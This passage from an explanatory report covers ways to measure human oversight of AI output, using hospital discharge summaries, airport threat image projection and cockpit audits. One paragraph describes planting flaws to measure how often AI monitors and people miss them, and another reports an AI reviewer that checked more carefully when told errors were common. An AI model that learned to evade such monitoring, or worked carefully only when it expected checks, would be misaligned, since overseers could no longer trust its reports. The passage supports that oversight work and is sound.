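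To measure the effect of a new rule, the hospital could introduce it on two of its eight wards each month, in random order. Until the last two wards adopted it, the hospital could compare wards with the rule to wards without it. If the supplier updated the AI system partway through, the update would affect both groups, so the hospital would be less likely to mistake its effect for the rule's. The before-and-after studies of surgical checklists had no simultaneous comparison group of this kind.

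The hospital also has to count the right thing. In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) tested a program that checks an AI's medical answers against fixed safety rules. They used Llama 70B, an open-weight model, on 2,935 scenarios drawn from patient encounters at three hospitals. Without the program, 24.9 percent of answers broke a rule. The share fell to 2.4 percent when the program tried to repair bad answers but nobody was available to take over, and to zero when it could also withhold an answer and refer the user to a clinician.

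The last result is almost guaranteed, because the program withholds answers that fail its own checks. No clinician handled the referred cases, so the result is not evidence about clinicians' judgement. An emergency physician then reviewed 30 answers without knowing that the program had allowed them, and rated five as potentially harmful. The errors included misinterpreted laboratory results and an unsuitable drug. The test was small, with one physician and 30 answers, but it shows why a hospital should have independent reviewers count harmful errors rather than count how often a summary breaks the rule.

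The hospital would also need about 3,400 summaries with each arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 8 harmful errors per 1,000 to 3. It would need more if doctors or wards differed greatly from one another.

### Planting errors in real work

Many airports constantly test how well their security staff spot weapons. A system called threat image projection adds images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of passengers' bags, then records whether the screener reports them. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these planted images, which 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. The system planted a threat in 2.9 percent of bags. When screeners reported something suspicious, they learned at once whether it was a planted image, and if so they examined the bag again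 without it.

A screener's score depends partly on luck, because some planted images are easier than others. Researchers call the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people the reliability of the test. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for anyone. A standard formula predicts the reliability of a test *k* times as long as one with reliability *r*:

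new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By this formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 planted images, and reaching 0.9 would take nearly 400.

Few doctors could be tested that thoroughly. A doctor who signs ten summaries a week, 3 percent of which contain a planted error, would need more than six years to see 100 planted errors. A group of 30 such doctors would see 100 in about eleven weeks, which is enough to estimate the group's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The hospital should therefore use planted errors to judge its workflow rather than individual doctors.

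The airport's scores predicted how screeners performed in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An earlier study found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another, so the link may vary between airports.

The result also depends on which errors the hospital plants. In the study by Dong and colleagues, experts caught 29 percent of planted ratings that were two points off and 55 percent of those four points off. A hospital could therefore raise or lower its catch rate just by choosing easier or harder errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded planted errors from subtle to blatant and reported detection at each level, and a hospital could avoid this problem by doing the same.

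Planted errors can look artificial too. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34 percent seemed to contain a visual flaw or an unrealistic situation. In some, the weapon appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to look for these signs instead of weapons. Doctors could similarly learn to spot planted errors instead of real ones if the planted errors were always absurd doses or never involved missing information.

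Omissions deserve special attention. Litvak's first set of planted errors was too easy, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting text from the papers. The seven errors that no AI reviewer found were all deletions. A hospital could make its test realistic by reusing errors that reviewers have found in past summaries, including omissions, in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. People are less likely to notice something they rarely see, and airports plant threats partly to counter this. Doctors who expect a planted error every few days may check more carefully, so their catch rate may fall if the hospital stops planting them. An AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) likewise checked more when it was told the error rate was higher, although that experiment did not test people. A hospital could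 measure the effect by planting errors at different rates in different teams.

It would also need a reliable way to catch any planted error that a doctor missed and remove it before the summary went out. If it could not guarantee that, it should use copies of old records.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies that use AI agents in their own research. The companies would plant flaws, such as a hidden security hole in code, and report the share that neither AI monitors nor people found. This measures the joint miss rate directly, without assuming that monitors and people miss flaws independently.

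### Reviewing what people accepted and rejected

Planted errors give the catch rate, but finding out how often staff reject correct output requires someone to review their decisions. *To Err Is Human* (2025) combines the two methods to test an AI that looks for mistakes in published papers. The study planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to see how many the AI found, and checked how many of the mistakes the AI flagged in 60 other papers were real.

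A hospital could do the same with its doctors. Suppose they accept 940 of 1,000 AI drafts and change the substance of the other 60. Reviewers compare a random quarter of the accepted drafts with the patients' records and find errors in 5 of 235, which suggests that about 20 of the 940 contain errors. They also review all 60 changed drafts and find that the doctors corrected an AI error in 40 and introduced an error into a correct draft in 20.

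| What the doctors did | AI draft was wrong | AI draft was right |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it | 20 (estimate) | 920 (estimate) |
| Changed it | 40 | 20 |

The AI was wrong about 60 times, and the doctors caught 40 of those errors, a catch rate of 67 percent. They also made 20 of about 940 correct drafts wrong, a wrongful override rate of about 2 percent. A hospital that reviewed only the changed drafts would know that most changes were improvements, but it wouldn't know that the doctors had missed a third of the AI's errors.

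The catch rate is much less certain than it looks, because it relies on only five errors in the sample of accepted drafts. Given normal sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45 to 85 percent. Reviewing more accepted drafts is the easiest way to narrow that range.

Reviewers should see the AI's version and the doctor's version in random order, without knowing which is which, because they may otherwise favour their colleague. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar review of AI-written research and code, and also proposes recording how severe each defect was and how long it took to discover. The time matters for a discharge summary because an error that the family doctor notices the next day may do less harm than one that nobody notices for a month.

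### Watching ordinary flights

A review can show that a doctor corrected an error, but often not how the doctor found it. Airlines can study this with the line operations safety audit. It developed from the work of University of Texas researchers, who assumed that crews face threats and make errors every day and focused on how crews managed them (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003).

In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on a scheduled flight and records each problem, whether the crew noticed it, what they did and how it ended. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) sets out ten conditions for a sound audit. Crews can refuse to take part, and observers record no names, dates or flight numbers. Management and the pilots' association sponsor the audit together, and nobody may use it to discipline a pilot. The FAA recommends at least 50 flights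 for each type of aircraft and a new audit every three years.

Observing many crews helps an airline decide whether to change a procedure or help the crews using it. If 5 percent of crews make a mistake in a required callout, those crews may need help, but if 50 percent do, the callout is probably badly designed. Observers also see shortcuts that pilots would never use during a formal check. The airline can share the good ones and correct what the FAA calls "false expertise", shortcuts based on a mistaken belief about what is safe.

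A hospital could ask respected colleagues from other wards to watch doctors finish at least 50 summaries on each ward. For every error a doctor corrected, the observer would note whether the doctor found it through a required step, from memory or through a habit such as reading the entries made since midnight. The share of corrections that came from habits would give the hospital a rough first estimate of what adaptive practice contributes. The estimate would be rough because another safeguard might have caught some of those errors later.

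Fifty observations are enough to reveal common problems but not to measure small changes. In an example from the FAA, an airline finds that 16 percent of flights have an unstable approach to landing. It changes its procedures and training, finds 12 percent three years later, and concludes that the changes worked. If it had observed 300 flights each time, the number of unstable approaches would have fallen from 48 to 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The example also has no comparison group, so something else might have caused the improvement.

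### When people perform for the measure

Pilots who think management is spying on them may give what the FAA calls an "angel" performance, following every rule while the observer is there. The FAA's *General Questions* claims that people may change their behaviour at first but soon return to normal if the observers are their peers. An airline can check this by comparing the first and last weeks of an audit, or observed flights with recorded data from other flights.

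The problem is worse when a score affects someone's job. European rules require extra training for airport screeners who find too few planted threats, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores. A hospital that paid doctors for a high catch rate would have to count their wrongful overrides as well. Doctors might also warn one another about planted errors.

People can improve the measure without improving safety. The FAA warns that crews may complete more of their checklists without detecting more errors, in which case the improvement is only "cosmetic". In the hospital, doctors could open every source document because the log records it, yet read no more carefully than before. The hospital would notice this if it tracked the share of errors doctors caught as well as the number of documents they opened.

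### Deciding which cases people should see

An organization can also use measurement to decide where a rule should end and human judgement should begin. Kim and colleagues (npj Digital Medicine, February 2026) describe a way to do this with AI systems that give each patient a risk score. Doctors first decide how reliable the AI must be. They might require that at least 99 percent of the patients it clears do not have the disease. The method then finds the highest cutoff for clearing patients that meets this requirement. It also finds the lowest cutoff above which the AI is reliable enough at identifying patients who have the disease. Patients who score between the two cutoffs fall into a "gray zone" and go to a human reviewer.

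Kim and colleagues applied this to two mammography systems cleared by US regulators, using 1,000 past cases. The first system was better overall at giving women with cancer higher scores than women without it (0.928 on the usual measure, compared with 0.882 for the second). But when the researchers required that no cleared case be a missed cancer, the first system could clear only 167 cases and the second 290. A hospital choosing by overall accuracy would have picked the system that left more work for its radiologists.

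This is a useful way to measure how many cases a fixed rule can settle at a chosen level of safety, but "no missed cancers" is less certain than it appears. Even if a new group of 290 cleared cases contained no cancers, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100. The researchers also chose the cutoffs using the same cases in which they counted the misses, so the cutoffs may do worse on new patients. They acknowledge that the strictest cutoffs depend on very few cases and that the method needs testing with doctors at work.

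The method also does not measure what judgement contributes. It sends uncertain cases to people, but radiologists found those cases difficult too. A hospital would still need to measure how often the radiologists were right about them.

### Rating the ability to adapt

All these methods measure how people deal with errors that occur during the test, but an organization may also want to know how well it would cope with a new problem. Hollnagel's resilience analysis grid, later called the resilience assessment grid, is a set of questions about this. In *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, Hollnagel (2010) asks people who know the organization well to rate four abilities on a scale from "excellent" to "missing". The last column applies them to the discharge summaries.

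| Ability | What it means | A question for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Act quickly and effectively when something happens | Can doctors write summaries safely if the AI fails on a Friday afternoon? |
| Monitor | Notice changes that could soon affect the work | Would anyone notice if the AI began to omit more test results? |
| Anticipate | Prepare for developments further ahead | Who plans for the supplier's next version? |
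| Learn | Change behaviour because of experience | Do repeated corrections lead to a new rule or a fix by the supplier? |

Hollnagel wants people to rate how the organization typically works rather than its recent accidents. He also argues that no single number can represent resilience, because resilience is something an organization does and different organizations need different balances of abilities. A fire brigade, for example, needs to respond well more than it needs to predict the distant future.

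The grid covers things that error counts miss, such as preparation for the next version of the AI. But it relies on people's opinions of their own organization, and no one has yet shown that a better rating means fewer errors. Safi, Thude and colleagues (2022), in *The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare*, found 12 studies that had used it. All reported that it helped them understand everyday work, but only two reported that anyone had made the suggested improvements, and only one had used the grid more than once. The questions were also often unbalanced, and one survey had 23 about responding but three about anticipating.

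Safi and colleagues also warn against averaging answers without checking that they measure the same thing, and note that the grid is not meant for comparing organizations. A ward could use the grid each year to decide what to work on, but could not use it to produce an estimate like the 7.5 errors that judgement prevents in the discharge example.

### Rare harm and work that leaves no record

The discharge example counts errors that could harm patients rather than actual injuries. Suppose that one in 50 of these errors injures somebody. Reducing errors from 8 to 3 per 1,000 summaries would then reduce injuries from 16 to 6 per 100,000. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, a hospital would need more than 170,000 summaries under each arrangement, which almost no hospital could collect alone. Counting errors is a practical substitute, as long as reviewers grade their severity.

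Adaptive practice is hard to measure because phone calls and other informal checks may leave no record. When doctors make an important change, the hospital could ask them to choose what prompted it from a short list: a required check, their own memory, a colleague or something else. This would take seconds, but doctors would sometimes forget, and they might credit the official check for something they found by chance.

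The hospital could also plant errors to test a particular habit, such as checking the entries made since midnight. Using copies of old records, it could give doctors drafts with errors that only those entries would reveal. Doctors with the habit should catch more of these errors than doctors without it, but that might be because they are more careful in general. The hospital should therefore also plant errors that the habit doesn't help catch. If both groups catch about the same share of those, but the doctors with the habit catch far more of the overnight errors, the habit probably explains the difference.
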